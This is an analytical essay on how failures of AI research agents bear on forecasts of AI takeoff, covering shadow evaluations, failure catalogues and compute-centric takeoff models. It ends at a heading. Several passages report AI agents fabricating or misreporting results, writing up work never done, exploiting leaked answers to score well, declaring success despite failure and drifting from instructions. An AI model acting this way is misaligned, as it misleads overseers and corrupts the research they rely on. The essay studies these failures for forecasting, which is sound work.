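# Turning the Observed Failures of AI Research Agents into Forecasts of AI Takeoff

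## Background: research agents, takeoff and the missing numbers

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human researchers. Forecasters care about it because of a possible feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and that research yields better AI. Capabilities might then grow much faster than they have so far, but they might not if some part of the research stays slow. Several groups have built mathematical models of the loop. Many of these are compute-centric, meaning they track AI progress as growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms.

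People often call the loop recursive self-improvement, but narrower quantities are safer to argue about. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests the most capable AI models, warns in a note that people have defined the term in very different ways and that this has caused a lot of confusion.

AI companies have started to give research work to AI agents, and people who read the agents' logs have started to publish descriptions of how the work goes wrong. These descriptions are in words, so they can't be entered directly into takeoff models, which take numbers as inputs.

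### A rejected paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central question of a machine-learning paper that was not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented processors for its experiments. It surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran its experiments and typeset a finished paper with almost no human help. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would and gave it 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject". A second agent, working on the question of a different paper, got a 2.

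What number should a forecaster change on reading this?

The agent's engineering went fine, so the experiment gives no reason to push back the date when AI takes over the coding in AI research. The rejection should push back the date when AI replaces the researchers themselves only for someone who expected an acceptance, and most of the people involved didn't. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors, whose median estimate for the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%. The engineering did surprise them, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve. Compared with these expectations, the results arguably point towards faster automation of coding and leave the forecast for replacing researchers about where it was.

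### Research agents and the work they do

A research agent is an AI model that plans, runs and writes up research over many steps with little human help. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, subagents and instructions.

The model and scaffold work in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to start a training run, and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing its next command. Over several days, this text grows too long for the model to take in at once, so the scaffold replaces the older parts with summaries, which may omit early instructions. A subagent is another running copy of a model that the main agent starts for a single job, such as reviewing a draft. The subagent does not receive the accumulated text.

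Every test result therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold. A forecaster would like to know which of them caused a failure, because a programmer can rewrite a scaffold in days, while fixing a weakness in the model usually requires more training.

The kind of work matters as much as the kind of agent. A task is verifiable if a program can quickly check whether it succeeded. Training a small language model to a given accuracy in less time is verifiable, because a program can run the code and time it. An agent can try hundreds of variants and keep whichever scores best, and developers can use the same score as a training signal for the next model. Open-ended research has no such score. Someone has to pick the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach has failed. In the case above, the experimenters had to ask people who had spent months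 on the same questions how well the agents had done.

AI research contains both kinds of work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide it into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They observe that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect generating and ranking ideas. They also find it unclear how far good benchmark results translate into productivity once an AI system has to fit into a real workplace.

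Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at a leading AI company is open-ended in this sense. The amount makes a big difference to the forecast, because if a company can get most of its progress by working on well-specified objectives, an agent that writes bad papers may still speed it up a lot.

### The quantities in a takeoff forecast

Modellers define the start and end of takeoff differently, so their estimates of its length are not directly comparable. The forecaster Tom Davidson built an early and influential model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives its median takeoff as 3.6 years, measured from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive labour across the economy to AI that could automate all of it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a different start and end in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its takeoff runs from the full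 automation of coding at a leading AI company to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With one author's settings, that takes under a year in 26% of simulations and under three years in 43%.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company triples the compute in a training run and finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute goes up sixfold. Research agents mainly improve the algorithms, because they can find a better training method within a week, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

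The AI Futures Project and others use the time horizon to connect effective compute with what AI can do. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's results to estimate the task length at which its chance of success was 50%. The 50% time horizon of the best models was around 110 minutes in early 2025 and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

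METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A forecaster therefore can't infer the time horizon of the agents above from the six days they had to work. METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. This puts them on the verifiable side of the line, so an agent's measured time horizon could keep doubling while its papers stayed bad.

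The remaining two quantities, labour uplift and progress speed-up, sound alike. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at an earlier baseline rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress speed-up at about two. The speed-up is usually much smaller than the uplift because labour is only one input to progress. Working faster doesn't give researchers more processors to run their experiments on.

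Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety organisation, has a worked example. Suppose the labour uplift is 4, so that the staff get as much done as if they did everything at four times the speed, meetings included. Their supply of compute for experiments stays the same. If labour gets a weight of 0.55 in research and experiment compute gets 0.45, research on algorithms goes $4^{0.55} \approx 2.15$ times as fast. But better algorithms account for only about two thirds of AI progress on this estimate. The rest comes from larger training runs, which continue at their old rate. The progress speed-up is then

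$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2.15+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1\approx 1.77,$$

which Redwood Research rounds to 1.75. To double the rate of progress, the uplift would have to reach about 5.3.

These constants are guesses. According to the post, the weight on labour could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, which would make the speed-up from the same fourfold uplift about 1.3 or 2.1. Estimates of the uplift that would double progress differ even more. Redwood Research understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic has written that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40, given the figure of 4 from its staff survey. Redwood Research is very sceptical of the 40 and suspects that the survey may not have measured labour uplift at all.

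That suspicion is reasonable, because "AI makes us four times more productive" can mean several things. It might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which overstates the benefit if people use AI for low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped. It might mean that AI is as good as having four times the staff, which is worth much less than having the same staff work four times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide, because AI can do 90% of the work, by some counts, and still leave a company far short of a tenfold productivity gain.

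### What a description leaves out

To use an observation in a takeoff model, a forecaster needs a quantity in the model's units, an estimate of its uncertainty, and a view of how it changes as AI improves. Time horizons come fairly close to meeting all three requirements. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, gives Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Time horizons also have a long-run doubling time.

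Even here, turning a time horizon into a research speed-up is hard. According to the note, someone would have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing the remaining code by hand. The forecast depends most on the future trend, which is also its least certain part. In the AI Futures Project's model, a single parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. There is little data on this parameter, and according to METR, varying it can move the arrival of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

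A list of failure modes (recurring ways in which an agent's work goes wrong) gives a forecaster none of these things directly. For example, the finding that the agents did not drop a failing approach and restart the project leaves open whether they lost half the project's value or all of it. Nor can a modeller simply count the loss as a lack of research taste, which is skill at choosing questions and experiments, because takeoff models measure taste as progress per experiment and a rejection isn't expressed in that unit.

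The uncertainty is also wide, because an agent that succeeded on half of all such projects would still fail two out of two a quarter of the time, though scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 don't look like near misses. Kirgis and colleagues introduced this kind of test, which they call a shadow evaluation, in the same paper, so there were no earlier results from which to estimate a trend.

A rough estimate from agents' logs would still be useful, because it only has to be better than a guess. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameter values are based on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

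People who fully accept the rejection can still disagree about what it means for takeoff. One view is that the failures are temporary and will disappear as AI improves. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes the past decade of AI as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". If this view is right, newer models should soon get clearly better reviews on the same sort of test. The opposite view is that the failures are in the step that will limit the pace of research, because even if agents do everything else in minutes, a project moves only as fast as somebody can work out what is worth trying. In that case, the engineering will keep improving, but the reviews will lag far behind.

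## What research agents get wrong

Whether these failures will fade or end up limiting the pace of research depends on what goes wrong. Forecasters can't learn that from a grade, but the agents' logs are more informative. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team behind the two runs spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs.

### The two projects

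Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they thought would be enough.

In one project, an agent studied whether developers can split a language model's persona into separate traits, measure them, and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, and the agent stopped exploring after five hours without pursuing the other two. It picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, and trained models towards each. It had hoped to show that the traits would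 carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but it dropped this claim after an early test found no effect. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned what had become the paper's main claim.

The other project was about TabPFN, a model that takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows stop resembling the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change without hurting accuracy. The alarm also had to exploit something specific to this kind of model. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist.

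The personas paper got the 2 out of 6. David Africa, who graded it, objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model that has just trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so the measure was partly circular. The TabPFN paper got the 1. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal existed. The agent had also proposed a simpler alarm that didn't use the model's internals, but Nguyen found it close to a copy of published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on synthetic data and 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

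Both graders knew that an AI had written the paper, and both had already answered the question in their own way. That could easily lower a grade by a point, but it probably doesn't explain these grades, because a subagent that saw only the finished PDF raised many of the same objections. NeurIPS would also have rejected both papers without review, because they ran onto a tenth page and the limit is nine. Blind review would not have been much more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

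The agents got a lot right. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent on the TabPFN project traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a replication seemed to reverse its negative result, it checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents made up or misreported results five times during the experiments, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. The literature reviews impressed both graders. People stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, to add 24 hours to the 120-hour deadline, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

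The coauthors who made forecasts beforehand mostly expected the way the agents failed. Seven of the twelve named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause, and ten expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take. They also gave a median chance of 60% that the agent would produce a novel and defensible answer, or one that impressed the grader, even without a publishable paper. The agents found a few minor things that interested the graders but didn't answer the questions. The coauthors were too pessimistic about honesty, as they were about engineering. Seven of eleven expected the agent to report results selectively, but the people who read the logs found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusions look better. The agents tended to drop marketable claims and report negative results.

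The estimates varied widely around the median, however. Two coauthors put the chance of a weak accept at 10% or less, and one put it at 95%.

### Five failures and their neighbours

Kirgis and colleagues group what went wrong into five failure modes. Each is easy to mistake for something else that should change a forecast differently.

Both agents showed poor judgement about the bar for good research, meaning how much evidence an expert would want before accepting a claim. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and treated the results as conclusive. The reviewing subagent should have corrected this. It never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, but it usually gave a "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended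 accepting early drafts.

The graders found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to the graders' own first approaches. The agents had trouble later, when a bad result or review undermined their work and they couldn't come up with another framing, a better experiment or a stronger test of the same idea. Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving. The agents mostly added caveats instead. In one of its last self-reviews, the personas agent criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". In Africa's account, each idea this agent threw out left it with "narrower and less interesting" ones.

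A researcher can backtrack without a new idea, by abandoning a hopeless approach and going back to exploring. The agents backtracked locally, by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but not at the level of the project. On the TabPFN project, the agent had more than 100 hours left when it rejected its last approach, and it never changed direction again. It could have asked a subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts for a fresh start, but it rarely used subagents for this, though it used them constantly for other jobs.

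One agent discarded six approaches in 14 hours, giving up its ambitious ideas too soon and on weak evidence. It then held on too long to the negative result that was left. The personas agent doesn't fit a simple pattern of stubbornness either, since it used its extra day to try a new method in a nine-hour test on three processors, and stopped when the test failed. A forecaster who models poor backtracking only as stubbornness would miss that an agent can also abandon ideas too early.

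Poor resource awareness means not understanding how much can be done with the remaining time, money and computing power. The agents could check all three at any time, and the logs show that they often did. Yet the personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. That looks like giving up early, which is a different fault, because an agent might know what it could achieve in seven hours and still stop. But giving up easily wouldn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, used up its $3,000 in just over two days when it repeated the TabPFN project. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge their own speed because they learn from human data, and people can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours as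 an agent can.

Instruction drift means that an agent increasingly neglects explicit instructions over a long run. Early on, the agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore, but they later ignored them. They also exceeded the length limits for the paper and the abstract. Each had one paid credit for the best AI reviewing tool available, but only one agent used it. Memory loss could produce the same behaviour if the scaffold's summaries had dropped the rules from the text the model reads, and Kirgis and colleagues lean towards this explanation. But an agent can also fail to follow a rule that is still in that text, and a longer memory wouldn't help with that. Asking an agent halfway through a run to state the page limit would distinguish the two explanations.

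### Why a symptom is not yet a mechanism

The personas agent stopped exploring after 5 hours of a planned 42. Which failure was that?

The scaffold barred the agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent rated the exploration as sufficient. The agent may therefore have stopped early because a subagent showed poor judgement in rating thin exploration as sufficient. The agent may also have drifted from its instructions, or failed to see that five hours was a small part of the time available. Or the first positive result may have fixed its attention on one method. The log records when the agent stopped and what it did next, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

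Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why the agent failed. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see epistemic lock-in, where later evidence no longer changes a conclusion the agent reached early. The paper also lists myopia and functional fixedness (seeing a thing only in its usual role) as possible causes. They settled on the term "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required without specifying why the agent couldn't do it.

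If the problem is lock-in, a fresh copy of the model with the same data but none of the history should propose something better than the old copy did. If the model lacks creativity, the fresh copy should do no better. The agents hardly ever tried a fresh start, so the two runs don't show which explanation is right.

The experimental setup could also have caused some of the symptoms. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. The OpenClaw bug also forced 14 restarts in that run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were about equally bad and failed in the same ways. That argument is weak, because there were only two runs and the one with 14 restarts got the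 lower grade. Their better evidence is that the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different scaffold, showed many of the same failures.

### Other catalogues of failure

Two runs can show that a failure happens, but not how often. Several other groups have looked for failures in more attempts or with other designs.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have a chain of AI agents turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Three attempts broke down while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that a venue for AI-written research accepted. They list six failure modes: falling back on defaults from the training data, drifting from the plan when the implementation gets hard, losing track of context, declaring success despite obvious failure, lacking knowledge of the field, and showing weak taste in designing experiments.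 The shadow evaluations found many of the same failures, except in implementation, which stopped most of Trehan and Chopra's attempts but went well for Opus 4.8 some months later. The systems were too different for this to count as a measured trend, but it fits the view that engineering failures disappear first.

In *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan took five recent papers and removed the new method from each. They gave an agent the data, the existing methods and the test code, and asked it to invent something better. Only 1 of 15 runs improved on the baseline. The tasks have an automatic score, which suggests that agents' failures aren't limited to work without one. However, the agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model that is much weaker than current ones.

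*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest catalogue of agent failures. It uses 100 tasks built from published papers in seven scientific domains. Each task describes what researchers knew and what puzzle remained, but withholds the published answer. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and thirty have a target that a program can compute. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs.

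Experts read complete runs, noted what went wrong and grouped their notes until no new kinds of failure appeared, which gave them 45 patterns. An AI judge then checked all 800 runs for these patterns, with access to the code, data and logs as well as the final report. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.85.

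The most common pattern, in 82.5% of the runs, was finding a serious flaw and not fixing it. In one run, the agent compared two models for forecasting heating and cooling demand, and a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had barely learned anything and did little better than guessing the average every time. The agent noticed this and called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. It still opened the abstract with the 22.4%, although a fair comparison would have taken one more line of code.

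This resembles the shadow evaluations, where the agents' reviews also found the main faults but the agents failed to act on them. The table pairs the five failure modes with the closest patterns from Fei and colleagues, though the definitions only partly overlap.

| Failure mode in the shadow evaluations | Closest patterns in the 800 runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the bar | Choosing a metric that misses the real objective | 68.1% |
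| | Leaving out strong comparison methods or controls | 46.8% |
| Uncreative response to setbacks | Finding a severe flaw and not fixing it | 82.5% |
| | Staying within a narrow set of hypotheses | 23.0% |
| Poor backtracking | Persisting with a dead end | 20.2% |
| | Tuning details instead of widening the search | 12.0% |
| Poor resource awareness | Underestimating the time, compute or difficulty | 9.9% |
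| | Stopping at the first sign of trouble | 16.1% |
| Instruction drift | Straying from the original goal | 7.8% |

These percentages are a poor guide to how much research value the failures destroy, so they are not suitable for copying straight into a takeoff model. The judge was told to report 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, with fewer allowed only for very limited runs. When an automatic checker rejected a report, the next attempt had to contain at least five more problems. A judge with these instructions will find something wrong with almost any piece of research, and on average it established about 16 of the 45 patterns per run. Some of the runs also scored well on the benchmark. Fei and colleagues illustrate the most common pattern with a chemistry run that got full marks, although its agent admitted that its main contrast was partly circular.

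The low figures in the table are equally hard to generalize from. A run averaged about 92 steps, so an agent had much less opportunity to forget its instructions or persist with a dead end than it would have over six days. The judge's labels are also least reliable for patterns that depend on the agent's reasoning, which include the most common pattern and persisting with a dead end.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying fault lies in the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. Their experiment can't really separate the two effects, because no model ran in more than one scaffold, and six of the eight ran in the same one, Claude Code. They also point out that a scaffold could reject a report until the agent has fixed the flaws it has admitted to. If that worked, the most frequent failure in their data would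 be partly a scaffold problem.

Their cases are more useful than their percentages, because they show how a failure changes when the task has a score. One task asked an agent to learn the solutions of equations from examples. The task's notes happened to include the exact solution to one of the equations, so the agent submitted that formula without ever opening the training data, and its error was close to zero. In another run, the score was the average of six parts, one of which was very low at −12.1. The agent correctly identified this part as the one that mattered, made one attempt at it, and then went back to a part where it was already ahead, which raised the average from −2.03 to −1.96. In both cases, the automatic score measured how well the agent was doing, but not whether it was working on the right thing.

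### Newer models

Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by the end of 2026, so a forecaster needs to know whether its successors still fail like this.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine agents on 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups and listed the conditions that a good one must meet. The agents received these conditions in advance and had no time limit. None of the 135 papers they produced met every condition.

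Unlike the shadow evaluations, this design separates misjudging the required standard from being unable to meet it. Agents that fail only because they misjudge the standard should do well when it is written down for them, and these agents didn't. The main metric is strict, since a paper has to pass every item on the list, but Lee and colleagues also found in the logs that agents backtracked too little, checked their own work too leniently and reduced the scope of their task. In early experiments, agents often quit before completing a paper, so the researchers relaunched them up to five times.

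The results on honesty look much worse than in the shadow evaluations. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception meant to make a result more compelling, whereas Lee and colleagues fail a paper for any mismatch between the text, the code and the experimental protocol, even a careless one. The main agent in the shadow evaluations was also told to check its subagents' results, and it caught five faulty ones that would otherwise have ended up in the papers.

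Integrity seems to be improving between model generations. Opus 4.8 passed the check on none of its 15 papers, and Opus 5.5 passed on 4. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 11. The last figure warrants some caution because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have graded its own papers leniently.

The newest evidence is about everyday research work rather than whole papers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a February attempt in which a model failed every task that one of the group's researchers tried to hand over. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October the group gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best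 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme.

A few weeks later Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in under a month, while the number of tasks done to an employee's standard stayed at zero.

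Both facts matter to a forecast. A report that is 82% right may save its author a day or no time at all, depending on how long it takes to find the other 18%. The two leading models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a forecaster who relied on the index would have missed the gap between them on real work.

Hong describes familiar faults in how models handle research tasks. They recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to review its own work is still an unreliable remedy. Hong's tasks come from one organisation that mostly analyses AI and doesn't build it, so they are weak evidence of how well the same models would design a training method. They do show that at least some of these weaknesses persist in models later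 than Opus 4.8.

### Does AI progress depend on this kind of research?

None of these studies measured whether the failures slow AI development. Kirgis and colleagues chose two conference submissions to represent work at the level of a top conference. That is a narrow sample of AI research, and much of what an AI company does is more incremental. Most of the tasks in the two larger studies come from other sciences.

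Kapoor and Narayanan think agents can speed up narrow work with a clear score, such as making existing systems more efficient, but that this won't lead to explosive progress. They expect open-ended research to matter, though they admit it remains to be seen whether explosive progress depends on it. They acknowledge that they are known sceptics of runaway self-improvement, and say they recruited coauthors who don't all share their views.

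Their exception is a big one because efficiency gains directly increase effective compute. But somebody has to decide which efficiency ideas deserve a large, expensive test, and that decision looks more like the work the agents did badly.

A company also doesn't need its agents to write publishable papers. The TabPFN agent took 14 hours to conclude that six approaches didn't work. Nguyen thought the agent had no right to generalise from those results, but wrote that in his own experience the signals it tested don't work. Although the paper deserved its rejection, its results would still have been useful to a colleague about to spend a month on the same signals.

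## What a compute-centric takeoff model takes as input

A failure can change a takeoff model's forecast only through the model's variables. Different models have different variables, so the same failure can matter a great deal in one and have no effect in another.

### Davidson's framework

Tom Davidson wrote the framework for Open Philanthropy and published it in 2023. Its numbers are out of date, but later models have kept its central loop. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can change the framework's parameters and rerun the model.

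Davidson starts with the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, using 2020 algorithms. The median guess is $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times less, and Davidson interpolates between the two figures to estimate the share of tasks AI can do at any level of effective compute. Automating tasks adds labour to AI research and chip design, which leads to better algorithms and chips. These raise effective compute, allowing AI to do more tasks.

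Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines "20% of cognitive tasks" by weighting each task by the wages people earned doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their software and workflows within a year. The task counts as automated only if there are also enough processors to run AI in place of everyone who now does it.

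The one-year allowance can keep a research agent's failures out of the model. Suppose instruction drift happens because the scaffold's summaries drop the early instructions. A programmer could fix that in much less than a year, so by Davidson's definition the agent can already do the task.

Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He gave a 10% chance that this takeoff would take under three months, 25% under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten, but warned that the probabilities were not robust. Takeoff is slower if only AI research tasks are counted, with a 10% chance of taking under a year and 30% under three. AI research is probably automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so takeoff measured this way starts when AI is speeding up progress less.

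The length of takeoff depends on the size of the gap in effective compute and how fast effective compute grows. If it grows fivefold a year, AI crosses a 10,000-fold gap in 5.7 years. At 100-fold growth a year, which Davidson thought possible, AI crosses the same gap in two years.

The failures of research agents bear mainly on the width of the gap. Davidson gave about a 40% chance to a takeoff of more than five years, partly because AI may be much better suited to some tasks than to others. It should do well where training needs only short tasks and where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Deciding that a week-old project has failed has neither property, so the shadow evaluations are some reason to widen the gap. But a failure lengthens takeoff only if it delays the end more than the start. If AI also needs better backtracking for the first 20% of tasks, both milestones come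 later, and takeoff starts later without lasting longer.

AI researchers earn a tiny share of the world's wages, so a weakness confined to research would barely change the percentage of tasks automated. It would have to affect takeoff through the feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and development. In Davidson's simulations, that speedup shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and agents that can't do open-ended research might contribute less to it.

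With Davidson's original settings, the model's forecast for AGI was 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the inputs moves the median AGI date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Separating coding from taste

Davidson's framework has no separate measure of how good a company's research ideas are. The AI Futures Project added one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which splits AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. Coding determines how fast a company can implement experiments, and research taste here includes learning from the results.

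AI takes over coding first. It reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The AI's research taste then has to catch up with that of the best human researcher. The company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) once it would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After that, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, unless progress stalls and has to wait for more compute.

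Three equations drive the model:

$$R=T\times X,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=S^{1-\beta}R,\qquad E=C\times S$$

$R$ is research effort. $T$ is research taste, the value a company gets per experiment, with the median human researcher set to 1. $X$ is experiment throughput, the rate at which the company completes experiments. $S$ is software efficiency, how many times further a unit of training compute goes than it did with a baseline year's algorithms. $C$ is training compute, $E$ is effective compute, and $t$ is time.

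The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Dividing the second equation by $S$ shows that software efficiency grows at a percentage rate of $S^{-\beta}R$. If $\beta$ were zero, constant effort would produce constant percentage growth. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, uses a central value of $\beta=0.315$. At that value, a company needs 24% more research effort after each doubling of $S$ to keep $S$ growing at the same percentage rate.

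Throughput depends on experiment compute $K$ and on the combined coding labour of people and AI, $L$:

$$X=\left[w\,(K^{0.65})^{\rho}+(1-w)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute and labour. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many coders get as much done as the original coders working ten times as fast. The parameter $\rho$ is about −0.155, which makes compute and labour mild complements. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which increases $L$.

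The developers model taste separately and assume that human taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the researcher at the 99.9th percentile getting 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median one. AI moves up this scale in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. At any given time, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's $T$ is the average over everyone left. An agent with worse taste than every researcher therefore has no effect on $T$, however poor that taste is, but it can still speed up research through $L$.

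### When taste alone is enough

Suppose AI has taken over all the research, and hold training compute and throughput constant. Better taste is now the only thing that can speed up research. Let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, so that $T$ is proportional to $E^m$. With training compute fixed, $E$ is proportional to $S$, and the growth rate of software efficiency becomes

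$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=S^{-\beta}\,T\,X\;\propto\;S^{m-\beta}.$$

If $m>\beta$, the growth rate rises with $S$, and progress accelerates even without more compute or better coding. If $m<\beta$, progress slows down. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity because the idealised equations reach infinity in a finite time, though physical limits would stop real progress well before that.

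With Lifland's central settings from December 2025, $m$ is 0.248. Each doubling of effective compute then improves taste by 19%, less than the 24% extra effort needed to keep up the pace.

The same equations give the time each doubling of taste takes. Taste doubles when $S$ has grown by a factor of $2^{1/m}$, and this multiplies the growth rate by $2^{(m-\beta)/m}$. Each doubling of taste therefore takes

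$$b=2^{\beta/m-1}$$

times as long as the one before. Lifland's values give $b\approx1.2$, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last.

The uncertainty is wide enough that 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings meet the condition. In 17% of them, $b$ is below 0.7, which makes the takeoff at least as explosive as the one in *AI 2027*, the scenario the same group published in April 2025. Missing the condition doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, since compute keeps growing and AI keeps getting better at coding. The median simulation goes from AC to superintelligence in about five years.

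A failure of research agents affects the condition only if the failure grows or shrinks as AI improves. Suppose poor backtracking wastes a fixed fraction of an agent's experiments. Taste is then lower by that fraction at every level of effective compute, but it still doubles as often, so $m$ is unchanged. The failure delays SAR without affecting whether progress accelerates afterwards. Compared with an agent that doesn't have the failure, $m$ is lower if the wasted fraction grows as AI tackles harder problems, and higher if the fraction shrinks, because part of the improvement then comes from wasting fewer experiments. Testing a single model once can't show which case applies.

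### Where the taste numbers come from

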